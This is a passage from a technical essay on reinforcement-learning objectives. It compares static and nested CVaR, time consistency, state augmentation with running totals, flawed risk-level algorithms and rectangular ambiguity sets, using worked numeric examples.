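Putting a transition *t* first scales the difference in utility between any two futures, *A* and *B*, by γ(*t*). If *B* is the empty trajectory, with a utility of 0, this gives *u*(*t* followed by *A*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*) *u*(*A*), where *r*(*t*) is the utility of *t* alone. Bowling and colleagues also prove the converse, so preferences have this form exactly when they satisfy all five axioms. Comparing the utility of *t* alone with that of *t* twice in a row gives the discount γ(*t*). If the utilities are 4 and 6, the second occurrence adds 2, so γ(*t*) is 2/4, or ½.

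If γ(*t*) = 1 for every transition, the axiom is equivalent to additivity, and the value is an expected undiscounted sum of rewards. Bowling and colleagues also state that the axiom is equivalent to memorylessness if γ(*t*) can be any nonnegative number. This equivalence holds only if γ(*t*) must be positive, because a multiplier of 0 makes all futures after *t* equally good.

### Goals that violate an axiom

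*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) had already shown that no Markov reward can express certain goals. Suppose there are two states with the same two actions, and a policy is acceptable if it chooses a different action in each state. Two policies qualify, and if both are optimal, both actions must be optimal in each state. But then choosing the same action in both states is also optimal. The same problem arises when a robot on a grid is told to keep moving in one direction, but any direction will do.

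The goal violates temporal γ-indifference and memorylessness because the right action in one state depends on what the agent does in the other. Adding the earlier choice to the state solves the problem. In tests on small, randomly generated environments, Abel and colleagues found inexpressible goals in nearly every setting they tried, so such goals also occur outside contrived examples. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function for a finite environment or reports that none exists.

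Another of their examples is less troubling. It is a goal under which one policy is acceptable and another is not, although the two differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. Pitis's axiom about actions that never arise excludes this goal. The measured total reward cannot express it either, because both policies produce the same trajectories.

Other goals violate independence. Suppose an agent maximises expected profit while keeping its expected safety score at or above 0. Option A has a profit of 1 and a safety score of 0, while option B has a profit of 3 and a safety score of −1, so the agent chooses A. If each option is mixed equally with a third that has a profit of 0 and a safety score of 1, both mixtures meet the safety condition. The mixture with B has an expected profit of 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the mixture with A, so the agent's preference reverses. Bowling and colleagues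 use a similar example to show that constrained goals do not fit their axioms.

Bowling and colleagues also discuss an agent that subtracts a penalty for variance from its expected total reward. The agent first receives a random reward of 0 or 1, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If the penalty is 4 times the variance, the best policy is to choose the opposite of the first reward, which makes the total always 1. They attribute the problem to temporal γ-indifference and recommend adding information to the state.

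This makes the best policy expressible, but the penalty also violates independence. A fair toss for 0 or 0.5 has a mean of 0.25 and a penalty of 0.25, so it is exactly as good as a sure 0. Independence requires them to remain equally good when each is mixed equally with a sure 0. But the toss becomes a one-in-four chance of 0.5, which is worth −0.0625, while the sure 0 is still worth 0. So no reward function on a larger state can express the whole ranking as an expected sum.

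Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, write that independence rules out risk-sensitive goals. They cite the Allais paradox, in which many people reverse their choice between two gambles when the part the gambles share changes. The claim is true of the variance penalty but not of every attitude to risk, since the exponential certainty equivalent satisfies independence.

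They also question completeness. Some people think that values such as justice and happiness cannot be compared, and an agent might likewise have no ranking of a walk on the beach against breakfast. That is different from finding them equally good. If two options are equally good, slightly improving one should make it the better option, but if they are incomparable, it may still not be better than the other. This objection applies to the measured total reward as much as to the recursive value, because both are numbers and any two numbers can be compared.

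## What happens when tail risk is measured at every step?

Designers of cautious agents often use conditional value at risk (CVaR), which violates the independence axiom. CVaR at level α is the mean of the worst fraction α of total rewards, such as the worst 5% when α = 0.05. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, describes CVaR as the most common risk measure in recent research on planning and reinforcement learning. Kupper and Schachermayer's theorem excludes CVaR, so a policy sequence's measured total reward under CVaR can differ from its recursive value.

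### The mean of the worst cases

An agent that maximises expected reward may accept a small risk of disaster for a slightly better average. Rigter gives the example of an aggressive treatment that works best for most patients but harms a few. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, mention a program that plans the shortest path to an organ for surgery and must avoid arteries and nerves. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, list other uses, including self-driving cars, HIV treatment and the sale of investments. Banking regulators have also adopted CVaR as a standard.

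An agent could instead maximise the worst possible reward, but then a one-in-a-billion outcome could determine its choice. CVaR equals the expected value at level 1 and approaches the lowest possible reward as the level approaches 0. Unlike the value at risk, which is the reward at the edge of the worst fraction α, CVaR also depends on how bad the rewards within that fraction are. Suppose the worst 5% of rewards run from −10 down to −20. If the lowest reward falls to −1,000, the 5% value at risk is still −10, but CVaR falls.

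The edge of the worst fraction can fall in the middle of an outcome. For example, let a fair gamble pay 0 or 6, and let the level be ¾. The worst three quarters consist of all the cases that pay 0 and half of the cases that pay 6. The 0 therefore has a weight of ⅔ and the 6 a weight of ⅓, which gives a CVaR of 2. Hau and colleagues state the general rule. If outcome *x*ᵢ has probability *p*ᵢ, then

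CVaR = the smallest possible value of *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

where the weights are not negative, add up to 1, and no weight *w*ᵢ is greater than *p*ᵢ/α.

CVaR satisfies the certainty and addition conditions because its weights add up to 1, as they do for the expected value. But it fails the nesting condition because measuring in two stages limits the weights differently from measuring once.

### Once or at every step

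Static CVaR is the measured total reward with CVaR as the measure, and nested CVaR is the recursive value. Many papers on reinforcement learning call the nested kind "dynamic", although, as *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) points out, dynamic risk measures in general need not be nested or time-consistent. Without discounting, the formula for nested CVaR in *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021) is, for three rewards,

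CVaR[*R*₁ + CVaR[*R*₂ + CVaR[*R*₃]]]

where each inner measurement depends on the state reached by then.

In 2010, Andrzej Ruszczyński derived this nested form for risk measures in general from monotonicity and time consistency. The main difficulty, as Çavuş and Ruszczyński (2012) explain in *Risk-Averse Control of Undiscounted Transient Markov Models*, is that a measure applied at step 10 could depend on everything that happened at steps 1 to 9. The agent could not then calculate a single value for each state. Ruszczyński therefore restricted the theory to measures that depend only on the present state, the probabilities of the next states and their values. Each state then has a single best recursive value, which backward induction finds for any plan with a fixed number of steps. Ruszczyński also developed methods for discounted problems without a fixed end.

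A constructed example with two fair coins shows how static and nested CVaR can differ. The agent tosses one coin after the other, each coin gives a reward of 0 or 2, and the CVaR level is ½. The total reward is 0, 2 or 4, with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼. The worst half of the cases consists of all those with a total of 0 and half of those with a total of 2, so the static CVaR is 1. Nested CVaR is calculated recursively, starting with the second coin, which is worth 0 because the worst half of its outcomes gives 0. The same is true of the first coin, so the nested CVaR is 0.

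With ten coins, the expected total is 10 and the static CVaR is about 7.54, because heads and tails partly offset each other. The nested CVaR is still 0, which is the total when every coin comes up tails, an outcome with a probability of 1 in 1,024. But if the agent tosses all ten coins at the same step, tail risk is measured only once, and the nested CVaR is also about 7.54.

This dependence on timing is a problem for an agent that learns from people's judgements. *RA-PbRL* (2024) describes two plans with the same distribution of total rewards. Both have a static CVaR of 0.41, but their nested CVaRs are 0.33 and 0.36. People who judge the plans by their total rewards will show no preference between them, so the agent cannot learn from these judgements which plan has the higher nested CVaR.

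### When the recursion prefers the gamble

Nested CVaR is the more cautious of the two in the coin example, but the less cautious in another constructed example. In the second example, the level is ¾, and a fair coin toss leads either to an empty state, which pays 0, or to a choice state, where the agent can take a sure reward of 1 or a fair gamble that pays 0 or 6.

| Plan for the choice state | Total rewards, with probabilities | Static CVaR | Nested CVaR |
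|---|---|---|---|
| Take the sure 1 | 0 (½), 1 (½) | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| Gamble | 0 (¾), 6 (¼) | 0 | ⅔ |

The gambling plan pays 0 in three quarters of cases, so its static CVaR is 0. The worst three quarters of cases under the safe plan are all those that pay 0 and half of those that pay 1, so its static CVaR is ⅓.

Backward induction begins in the choice state, where the gamble is worth 2 and the sure reward is worth 1, so it selects the gamble. One step earlier, the possible values are 0 and 2, and the mean of the worst three quarters is ⅔. The resulting plan has the highest nested CVaR but the lower static CVaR.

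The weights explain how measuring risk twice can make an agent less cautious. Static CVaR gives the 6 no weight because it falls in the best quarter of cases. In the nested calculation, the better branch keeps a weight of ⅓ at each step, so the 6 has a weight of ⅓ × ⅓ = 1/9 and adds ⅔ to the nested value.

The example also shows how CVaR violates independence. The gamble has a better CVaR than the sure reward, but the order reverses when each is mixed equally with a sure 0.

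### Changing the plan halfway

An agent that maximises static CVaR at the start will plan to take the sure 1. If it reaches the choice state and applies the same measure to the remaining rewards, the gamble is worth 2 and the sure reward 1. The agent now prefers the gamble, even though its original plan accounted for the possibility of reaching this state.

The agent has become less cautious because the worst three quarters now cover different cases. At the start, they include every case in the empty state, which leaves room for only the worst half of the cases in the choice state. The gamble always pays 0 in that half. After the agent reaches the choice state, they are the worst three quarters of the cases in that state alone, and the gamble pays 6 in some of them.

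Shapiro's definition of time consistency in *On a time consistency concept in risk averse multi-stage stochastic programming* (2008) rules out such a change. Under this definition, whether a decision is optimal in a given state must not depend on states that can no longer occur. The plan to take the sure 1 breaks this rule because it would not be optimal without the empty state.

*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021) compares three kinds of agent. The first applies CVaR afresh at the same level at every decision, so it may abandon its own plans. The second commits at the start to the plan with the highest static CVaR. The third maximises nested CVaR, so backward induction gives it a plan it will not want to change. As the level approaches 0, all three agents maximise the worst case and the conflict disappears.

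However, some plans with the highest nested CVaR do not remain optimal. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) traces this to CVaR not being strictly monotonic, meaning it does not always rise when an outcome improves. As with the minimum, if only the bad branch affects a plan's value, the plan can include a poor choice in a good branch and still be optimal at the start.

Time consistency is also possible with different levels at different steps. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) starts from a given plan and constructs one-step measures that make it time-consistent, if no other plan is uniformly better. In the gambling example, we can use level ¾ for the coin toss and level ½ in the choice state. The gamble is then worth 0 in that state, so backward induction selects the sure 1, and the recursive value is ⅓, the same as the static CVaR. But we worked out the second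 level from a plan we already knew. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) describes finding such levels as non-trivial, and instead compares an agent trained on static CVaR with one trained on nested CVaR.

### Which is more cautious?

Rigter writes that nested CVaR can be much more conservative than static CVaR, because it compounds the risk of poor outcomes at every step. In *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures*, Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian (2011) report hearing a similar concern from managers and show that it does not hold in general.

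Their counterexample has two steps, each with four equally likely branches, and a level of ¾. They state it in costs, but we can restate it in rewards by placing prizes of 9 at some of the 16 end points and 0 at the others.

| Where the prizes are | Static CVaR | Nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Two in each of two first-step branches | 0 | 1 |
| One in each of three first-step branches and four in the other | 2.25 | 0 |

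In the top row, 12 of the 16 end points have a value of 0, so the static calculation leaves out the prizes. The nested calculation gives each of the two branches with prizes a value of 3, and one of them is among the worst three. In the bottom row, the nested calculation gives three branches a value of 0 and then leaves out the fourth, where every end point has a prize.

Which measure is more cautious depends partly on how a loss comes about. In a constructed example, an agent can accept a sure loss of 4 to avoid the risk of losing 5. Two independent safeguards operate in sequence, and the tail level is 0.1.

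| The agent loses 5 if | Probability that each safeguard fails | Probability of the loss | Static CVaR | Nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both safeguards fail | 10% | 1% | −0.5 | −5 |
| either safeguard fails | 5% | 9.75% | −4.875 | −3.75 |

A loss that requires two failures makes up only a tenth of the worst tenth of cases. But the nested calculation gives failure a weight of 1 at both steps, so it treats the loss as certain. An agent that maximises nested CVaR will therefore accept a sure loss of 4 to avoid a 1% chance of losing 5. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* contains a similar case, in which an agent with a level of 0.1 accepts the same sure loss to avoid an extremely remote chance of losing 5.

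If one failure is enough to cause a loss, nearly all of the worst tenth of cases are losses, so an agent that maximises static CVaR gives up the 4 to avoid the risk. Nested CVaR gives failure a weight of only ½ at each step, so an agent that maximises it keeps the 4 and takes the risk.

### How far apart can the two values be?

Results by Iancu and colleagues imply that nested CVaR at level α over *T* steps is never lower than static CVaR at level α^*T*. Each measurement can multiply the probability of a branch by at most 1/α, so *T* measurements can multiply the probability of a trajectory by at most 1/α^*T*. Static CVaR at level α^*T* is the minimum over all weights within that limit. These include every set of weights available to the nested calculation, so the static value cannot be higher than the nested one.

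The ten coins reach this bound. With α = ½, the level α¹⁰ is 1/1,024, which is the probability of ten tails. The bound is little reassurance for long plans, because at level 0.05 over ten steps it is the mean of the worst one in ten trillion cases.

Nested CVaR also never exceeds the expected total reward. But for every level α strictly between 0 and 1, it exceeds static CVaR in some problems. Suppose a prize requires two successes in a row, each with probability √(1 − α). The agent misses the prize with probability α, so the static CVaR is 0. But the probability of failure at each step is less than α, so the worst α fraction of outcomes at each step includes some successes, and the nested CVaR is positive.

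Iancu and colleagues calculate the least strict way to guarantee that a recursive value never exceeds the static CVaR at level α. In a state that the agent reaches with probability *p*, the recursion must use the level (*p* − 1 + α)/*p* if *p* is greater than 1 − α, and the worst case otherwise. For the choice state in the gambling example, this gives a level of ½. At α = 0.05, the recursion must use the worst case in every state that the agent reaches with a probability of 95% or less, because the worst 5% of all cases might then include only a small fraction of what can happen in that state, and those could be its very worst outcomes.

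The opposite guarantee is easier to meet. Over two steps, a recursion that uses level √α at both (about 0.22 for α = 0.05) is never lower than the static CVaR at level α. For two-step problems with non-negative costs and equally likely branches, Iancu and colleagues measured how close a recursion comes to static CVaR by the largest possible ratio between the two values. By this measure, the closest recursion that never overstates the risk was always nearer to static CVaR than the closest one that never understates it.

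## Can recursion maximise the measured total reward if it carries more information?

Backward induction can miss the best plan because the best control in a state may depend on what happened earlier or on what could have happened elsewhere. The modeler decides what goes into the state, so one remedy is to add the missing information to it. For many objectives, adding a single number, the reward collected so far, is enough.

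### Adding past rewards to the state

In an earlier example, an agent values its total reward at its square root. The first step brings 5, and the second offers either a sure 1.2 or a coin toss for 0 or 4. Backward induction chose the sure 1.2, although the toss is better when judged by the total reward. If the state includes the reward collected so far, the agent can compare totals at the second step.

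| Collected so far | Expected utility with the sure 1.2 | Expected utility with the toss | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | √1.2 ≈ 1.10 | (√0 + √4)/2 = 1 | sure 1.2 |
| 5 | √6.2 ≈ 2.49 | (√5 + √9)/2 ≈ 2.62 | toss |

A policy can now choose a different control for each running total, so backward induction finds the best plan. The method works because the agent takes the expected value of a final utility, and expected value satisfies the nesting condition.

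We can also turn the objective into an ordinary expected sum by defining each step's reward as the rise in utility, as before. Rewards of this kind can depend on the whole past, but here they depend only on the running total before and after the step.

David Kreps outlined a similar device in 1977, according to Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*.

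Tracking the running total takes more computation when more totals are possible. Ten coins that each give a reward of 0 or 2 have 1,024 possible histories but only 11 possible totals. If the first coin gives 0 or 1, the second 0 or 2, the third 0 or 4 and so on, every history has its own total, so tracking the total saves nothing over tracking the full history. When rewards can take any value in a range, the agent has to round the running total to a grid.

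### Maximising static CVaR

In 2011, Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott used a running total to maximise static CVaR. Their method relies on another way of writing CVaR:

CVaR = the largest value, over all *b*, of *b* − E[(*b* − *X*)⁺]/α

Here *X* is the total reward and (*b* − *X*)⁺ is the shortfall, the amount by which *X* falls below the target *b*, or 0 if it does not. A small increase in *b* raises the first term by the same amount, and raises the expected shortfall by that amount times the probability that *X* is below *b*. Because the expected shortfall is divided by α, the expression rises until that probability reaches α. The best *b* is therefore the upper edge of the worst fraction α of totals. For this *b*, the expected shortfall divided by α is the average distance from *b* down to those totals, so subtracting it from *b* gives their mean.

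For a fixed *b*, a plan affects only the expected shortfall, which is the expected value of a function of the total. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Start with the target *b* and subtract each reward as it arrives, so that the state always includes the remaining target.
2. Work backwards, selecting the control with the smallest expected shortfall for every state and every remaining target.
3. Calculate *b* − (smallest expected shortfall)/α for each starting target *b*, and use the *b* with the highest result.

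The agent maximises over both plans and targets, so it can do so in either order.

We can test this on the earlier example, where the CVaR level is ¾. A fair coin leads either to an empty state, which pays 0, or to a state with a choice between a sure 1 and a fair gamble for 0 or 6. Backward induction with nested CVaR chose the gamble, although choosing the sure 1 gives a higher static CVaR.

| Target *b* | Expected shortfall in the choice state with the sure 1 | With the gamble | Better choice | *b* − (overall expected shortfall)/α |
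|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 0 | ¼ | sure 1 | ⅙ |
| 1 | 0 | ½ | sure 1 | ⅓ |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | either | 0 |
| 6 | 5 | 3 | gamble | 0 |

The best target is 1. With this target, the agent takes the sure reward and gets a static CVaR of ⅓. It will still choose the sure reward when it reaches the choice state, as long as it keeps minimising the shortfall from its original target.

In practice, the agent tries values of *b* at regular intervals. If the total reward is bounded, the agent only needs to search between the lowest and highest possible totals. With an interval of ε, the result falls short of the maximum by at most ε, because moving *b* down to the nearest grid point below it lowers the expression by at most ε.

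Errors in the expected shortfall matter more because the formula divides them by α. Ávila Pires and colleagues state that a plan whose expected shortfall is within ε of the smallest possible loses at most 4ε in CVaR, but this condition does not guarantee that bound when α is small. For example, the expected shortfalls of a sure 0 and a 5% chance of losing 1 never differ by more than ε = 0.05, but at level 0.05 their CVaRs are 0 and −1, a difference of 20ε.

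### Which other objectives allow this?

Ávila Pires and colleagues generalise the method by letting the user choose the starting value of the running total, which they call the stock. To aim for a total of 3, for example, the user starts the stock at −3 and the agent tries to finish at 0. With discounting, the agent adds each reward to the stock and then divides the result by the discount factor, which keeps the stock in the same units as later rewards. If the factor is ½, a reward of 3 now is worth as much as 6 at the next step, so it adds 6 to the next stock.

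For every state and stock, the algorithm keeps the full distribution of later rewards and selects the control that gives the best distribution of the stock plus those rewards. Marthe and colleagues studied the same procedure without a stock and found that it could maximise a measure only if the measure's ranking of two prospects stayed the same when the same reward was added to both and when both were mixed with a third. With a stock, the first condition is unnecessary because the stock already contains the earlier rewards. Every expected utility meets the second condition, so the algorithm can maximise any expected utility in a plan with a fixed number of steps and no discounting.

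With discounting, the guarantee also requires that if one distribution is at least as good as another, it remains so when all the outcomes in both are multiplied by the discount factor. For problems without a fixed end, the guarantee also requires that a small change in the distribution changes the objective by at most a proportional amount.

| Objective | Fixed end, no discounting | Fixed end, discounting | No fixed end, discounting |
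|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest expected shortfall from a target | guaranteed | guaranteed | guaranteed |
| Smallest expected distance from a target | guaranteed | guaranteed | guaranteed |
| Smallest expected squared distance from a target | guaranteed | guaranteed | not guaranteed |
| Highest probability of exceeding a target | guaranteed | guaranteed | can fail |

The failure in the last row comes from endless postponement. Suppose the objective is to maximise the probability of a positive discounted total. At each step, the agent can either wait, which gives a reward of 0, or finish, which gives a reward of 1. Finishing makes the discounted total positive however late it happens, so waiting one more step is just as good as finishing now, provided the agent finishes later. A recursion that breaks ties in favour of waiting can therefore select waiting at every step, so that the agent never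 finishes.

The method can also maximise some objectives that are not expected utilities. One example assigns 1 to a plan that is certain to avoid a negative total and 0 to every other plan. No reward function can turn this objective into an expected sum, even if rewards are allowed to depend on the stock. But for problems with no fixed end, only expected utilities satisfy the guarantee's conditions.

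Recursion fails for some objectives even in short problems, because the best control in one branch depends on another branch. Suppose the agent wants a total of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and judges a plan by how far its distribution is from this one. A sure 0 and a sure 1 are equally far from it, but if half the cases already lead to 0, only a sure 1 in the other half matches it exactly. Recursion also fails for static CVaR if the agent uses it directly to choose each control, because static CVaR becomes an expected utility only with the target *b*.

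Ávila Pires and colleagues built a learning agent, DηN, whose neural network takes the stock as an extra input and estimates the distribution of later rewards for each action. They tested it in small grid worlds and in the Atari game Pong. In Pong, changing the starting stock let a single trained agent reach different specified scores within a range. With ordinary rewards, each desired score would need its own reward function and possibly its own agent.

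### Why carrying a risk level fails

A running total can become arbitrarily large, which makes it awkward to divide into a grid. In 2015, Yinlam Chow and colleagues proposed an algorithm for static CVaR that carries a risk level between 0 and 1 instead of a running total. Other researchers built on it, including to plan the motion of automated vehicles. But Hau and colleagues proved that the algorithm can miss the best plan no matter how finely one divides the risk levels.

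The algorithm starts from a formula that is correct for any given plan. CVaR is the smallest weighted mean of the totals when no weight exceeds the outcome's probability divided by α. We can first choose the total weight of each branch and then divide that weight among the outcomes inside it. If a branch has probability *p* and weight *w*, the smallest weighted mean inside it is its CVaR at level α*w*/*p*. For two branches,

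CVaR at level α = the smallest value of *w*₁ × (CVaR of branch 1 at level α*w*₁/*p*₁) + *w*₂ × (CVaR of branch 2 at level α*w*₂/*p*₂)

To find the best plan, Chow and colleagues' algorithm first selects the best control in each branch at every possible level, then looks for the weights that give the smallest value.

Hau and colleagues give an example with α = ½ and two equally likely states. The second state always gives a reward of 10. In the first, the agent can choose a certain reward of 0 or a gamble that gives −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. The table shows the weighted values for several weights on the first state.

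| Weight on the first state | With the gamble | With the sure 0 | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Smallest value | −14 | 0 | 4 |

A plan has to use a single control in the first state, and its CVaR is the smallest value in that control's column. The best plan therefore takes the sure 0, for a CVaR of 0. The algorithm instead picks the better control for each weight, and the smallest of those values is 4, which neither plan achieves. In effect, the agent chooses its control after seeing the weights, whereas the worst weights should depend on that choice.

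The same mistake can lead to the wrong plan. In another of their examples, the second state gives a reward of 200, and the first offers three controls: a certain reward of 0, an equal chance of −100 or 400, and a control that is best only for agents that are only slightly risk-averse. At level ½, the gamble is best, with a static CVaR of 50. The algorithm selects one of the other two controls and reports a value of 100, but the true CVaR of its plan is 0.

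Godbout and Durand use this example to trace the failure to how the algorithm evaluates its own plan. One plan it can return takes the sure 0 at levels up to ½ and the third control at higher levels. With equal weights on the two states, the level in the first state is ½, so the plan takes the sure 0. The algorithm then calculates ½ × 0 + ½ × 200 = 100.

The plan's total is in fact 0 or 200 with equal probability, so it is 0 throughout the worst half of cases. To get this result, the calculation must put all the weight on the first state while the plan still takes the sure 0. But putting all the weight on that state raises its level to 1, where the plan's rule selects the third control. The calculation therefore never combines the control the agent actually uses with the weight needed to find the plan's true CVaR.

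Godbout and Durand prove that the reported value is never lower than the true CVaR. The two are equal exactly when a set of worst-case weights is compatible with the risk levels and controls along every trajectory. Such weights always exist for a plan that ignores the risk level. Hau and colleagues suspect that researchers overlooked the problem because the formula works for evaluating a fixed plan.

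The algorithm was also attractive because a single policy, with the state and risk level as inputs, was supposed to be optimal for every starting level. The example with three controls shows that this is not true in general. Agents that start at levels ¼, ½ and ¾ should each use a different control in the first state, but under their best plans all three arrive there at level ½. Godbout and Durand recommend finding a separate plan for each starting level. It remains unclear how often the evaluation error occurs and whether one can detect it without calculating the plan's static CVaR separately.

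### Entropic value at risk and value at risk

Hau and colleagues found a larger problem with a similar method for entropic value at risk (EVaR), which is never higher than CVaR at the same level:

EVaR = the largest value, over all β > 0, of −(1/β) log(E[exp(−β*X*)]/α)

Ni and Lai's 2022 method can give the wrong value even for a fixed plan. If the reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability and α is ¾, the EVaR is about 0.14, but the method gives ⅓. Hau and colleagues provide a correct formula for evaluating a plan, but it also fails when the agent uses it to choose a plan.

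Without discounting, a simpler solution needs no extra state. For a fixed β, the expression is the exponential certainty equivalent with λ = −β, minus log(1/α)/β. The second term does not depend on the plan, so ordinary backward induction finds the best plan for each β, and the agent can then choose the best β. As with the target *b*, both choices are maximisations, so their order does not matter.

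Carrying a risk level does let recursion maximise value at risk. Hau and colleagues define this as the highest amount that the total falls below with probability at most α. The agent can divide this probability among the branches and find the highest amount that every branch can then reach. It chooses both the division and the controls to make that amount as high as possible, so it never has to swap a maximum with a minimum.

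This solves the earlier problem with the median, where α = ½. The first step led to a state worth 10 with probability 0.4, and otherwise to a choice between a sure 1 and a gamble that paid 10 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. Backward induction took the sure 1, so the plan's median was 1. If the agent instead assigns the whole permitted probability of falling short, ½, to the choice state, the total may fall short of 10 in 0.5/0.6, or about 83%, of the cases that reach that state. The gamble falls short in only 60% of them, so the agent takes it and the plan's median is 10.

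### When only the largest reward counts

The running total is the wrong addition to the state if the total reward is not the sum of the individual rewards. If only the largest reward counts, as in the drug discovery example, the state needs to include the largest reward so far instead.

Quah and Quek's 2006 method wrongly swapped the expectation and the maximum. The swap never overestimates the value, but it can underestimate it because it doesn't account for the agent keeping its earlier reward if the next one is worse.

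This can change the agent's choice. Suppose the agent can take either a sure 1.2 or a fair toss for 0 or 2. If it has received no reward yet, the sure reward is better, since the toss has an expected value of 1. If it has already received a reward of 1, the toss is better, because the largest reward will then be 1 or 2, averaging 1.5. The swapped calculation values the toss at 1 in both cases, so it always selects the sure reward.

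Tang and colleagues credit Gottipati and colleagues (2020) with pointing out the error, and say that later methods, such as that of Veviurko and colleagues (2024), corrected it by adding variables to the state. If the state includes the largest reward so far, the agent can update that number at each step and take the expected value of the final one. Backward induction applies again because the final number is known at the end.

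### Carrying several numbers backwards

Tang and colleagues leave the state unchanged and pass more information back from later steps. Their method needs a starting value for the end of the process, a rule for updating one or more statistics with each reward, and a final calculation that turns the statistics into a value.

For the average reward per step, the statistics are the number of rewards and their sum. If the rewards are 2, 3 and 0, working back from the end gives one reward with a sum of 0, then two with a sum of 3, then three with a sum of 5. The final calculation divides 5 by 3 to get the average. If we passed back only the average, we would get 1.5 for the last two rewards and could not combine it correctly with the 2, because we would not know how many rewards it represented. The largest and smallest rewards give the range in the same way, and the number, sum and sum of squares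 give the variance.

These statistics are enough to evaluate a trajectory, but choosing the best trajectory can be harder. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0 and then chooses between a single reward of 5 and three rewards of 4. The single reward has the higher average from the choice onward (5 against 4), but the three rewards give the higher average over the whole trajectory (3 against 2.5). Tang and colleagues define an optimal policy as one that is at least as good as any other from every state, and this example has no such policy.

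In their experiments, the way rewards were combined visibly affected behaviour. In a simulated lunar landing, an agent that maximised the largest discounted reward used its engines aggressively and risked a crash, while one that maximised the smallest reward descended cautiously. Another agent maximised the discounted sum minus the variance of the rewards along the trajectory. It stayed in the air until the mission ended, because a successful or failed landing would have brought a large reward or penalty and increased the variance.

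Tang and colleagues also applied the method to investment portfolios. They trained an agent to directly maximise the Sharpe ratio, which divides an investment's return above a safe rate by the variability of that return. In a comparison over five random seeds, their agent performed better than existing methods in the test period.

When rewards are uncertain, the recursion generally has to pass back the full distribution of the statistics. For the sum, expected values are enough because the expected total equals the total of the expected rewards. They are not enough for the average. Suppose a process is equally likely to bring one reward of 4 or three rewards of 2. The average reward is 4 or 2, so its expected value is 3. But dividing the expected sum, 5, by the expected number of rewards, 2, gives 2.5.

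Tang and colleagues show how to calculate the full distribution for a given policy, but learning the best policy is harder. Even for the discounted sum, repeated updates towards the best policy bring the expected values steadily closer to the correct ones, but may not do so for the distributions. Tang and colleagues expect this difficulty to persist for other ways of combining rewards and leave a full investigation to future work.

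## What changes when the probabilities themselves are unknown?

So far, the agent has known either the probability of each outcome or only which outcomes are possible. Often its knowledge is in between, because several probability models fit what it has seen and it has no basis for saying how likely each one is. Economists call this ambiguity. A common rule is to calculate each plan's expected total reward under every model and choose the plan whose lowest expected total is highest. Rigter explains that this makes the agent cautious about which model is right but neutral about chance within each model. Rigter also gives the usual objection, that the agent may do worse in the vast majority of cases for the sake of one that is highly unlikely.

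The lowest expected total is a measured total reward, where the measure is the lowest expected value over all the models. The recursive value applies this measure at every step, so it can use a different model each time.

### Two tosses of an unknown coin

In a constructed example, a coin lands heads with probability 0.2 or 0.8. The agent doesn't know which, but the probability is the same for every toss. The agent tosses the coin twice and receives a reward of 1 if the results match and 0 otherwise.

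If the probability of heads is 0.8, two heads have probability 0.64 and two tails 0.04, so the results match with probability 0.68. By symmetry, the other coin gives the same probability, so the measured total reward is 0.68.

The recursive calculation starts with the second toss. After heads, the agent needs another head, and the lower of the two probabilities is 0.2. After tails, it needs another tail, and the lower probability is again 0.2, from the coin that favours heads. The recursive value of the bet is therefore 0.2, whichever way the first toss lands. An agent that maximises the recursive value will accept a sure 0.5 instead of the bet, while one that maximises the measured total reward will refuse it.

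The recursion has in effect valued a coin that favours tails after heads and heads after tails, which neither model allows. The problem would disappear if the agent could assign probabilities to the two models. Whatever those probabilities were, both calculations would give an expected reward of 0.68.

### Rectangular sets

A set of models is rectangular if it contains every combination of its one-step models. Each combination takes the probabilities for the first step from one model and, for each result of that step, the probabilities for the next step from any model in the set. The two coin models give two choices for the first toss, two for the second toss after heads and two for the second toss after tails, so the smallest rectangular set containing them has eight models. In the worst of these, the results match with probability 0.2, so the measured total reward for the larger set is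 also 0.2.

The two values agree for every rectangular set. Under a single model, the expected total is the immediate reward plus the expected later total, averaged over the results of the first step. If the set is rectangular, any choice for one result is compatible with any choice for the others, so we can minimise the later total separately for each result, as the recursive calculation does. The nesting condition therefore holds for rectangular sets, while the certainty and addition conditions hold for any set because they hold under each model.

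If the set is not rectangular, the recursion also includes combinations of probabilities that the set leaves out. A plan's recursive value can then be lower than its measured total reward, but never higher. Nested CVaR, by contrast, can be too low or too high.

Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, consider an agent that applies the lowest-expectation rule in every situation it can reach. They prove that, under some standard assumptions, the agent is time-consistent exactly when its set of models is rectangular and it updates each model separately by Bayes' rule. *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (2023) extends the condition to other attitudes to ambiguity by stating it as a relation between the certainty equivalents used at the start and at each step.

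A set that a designer builds up step by step is automatically rectangular. Epstein and Schneider give the example of a walk that goes up or down by one at each step, where the agent knows only that the probability of going up lies in an interval, such as 0.4 to 0.6. If any value in the interval is possible after any history, the set contains every combination of those values.

The gap arises when the designer's set describes whole processes, such as a coin whose bias never changes. The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent use another such set, which contains all processes within a fixed statistical distance of a reference process. This limit applies to the whole process, so a large deviation at one step leaves less room for deviations at others.

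### What the larger set lets in

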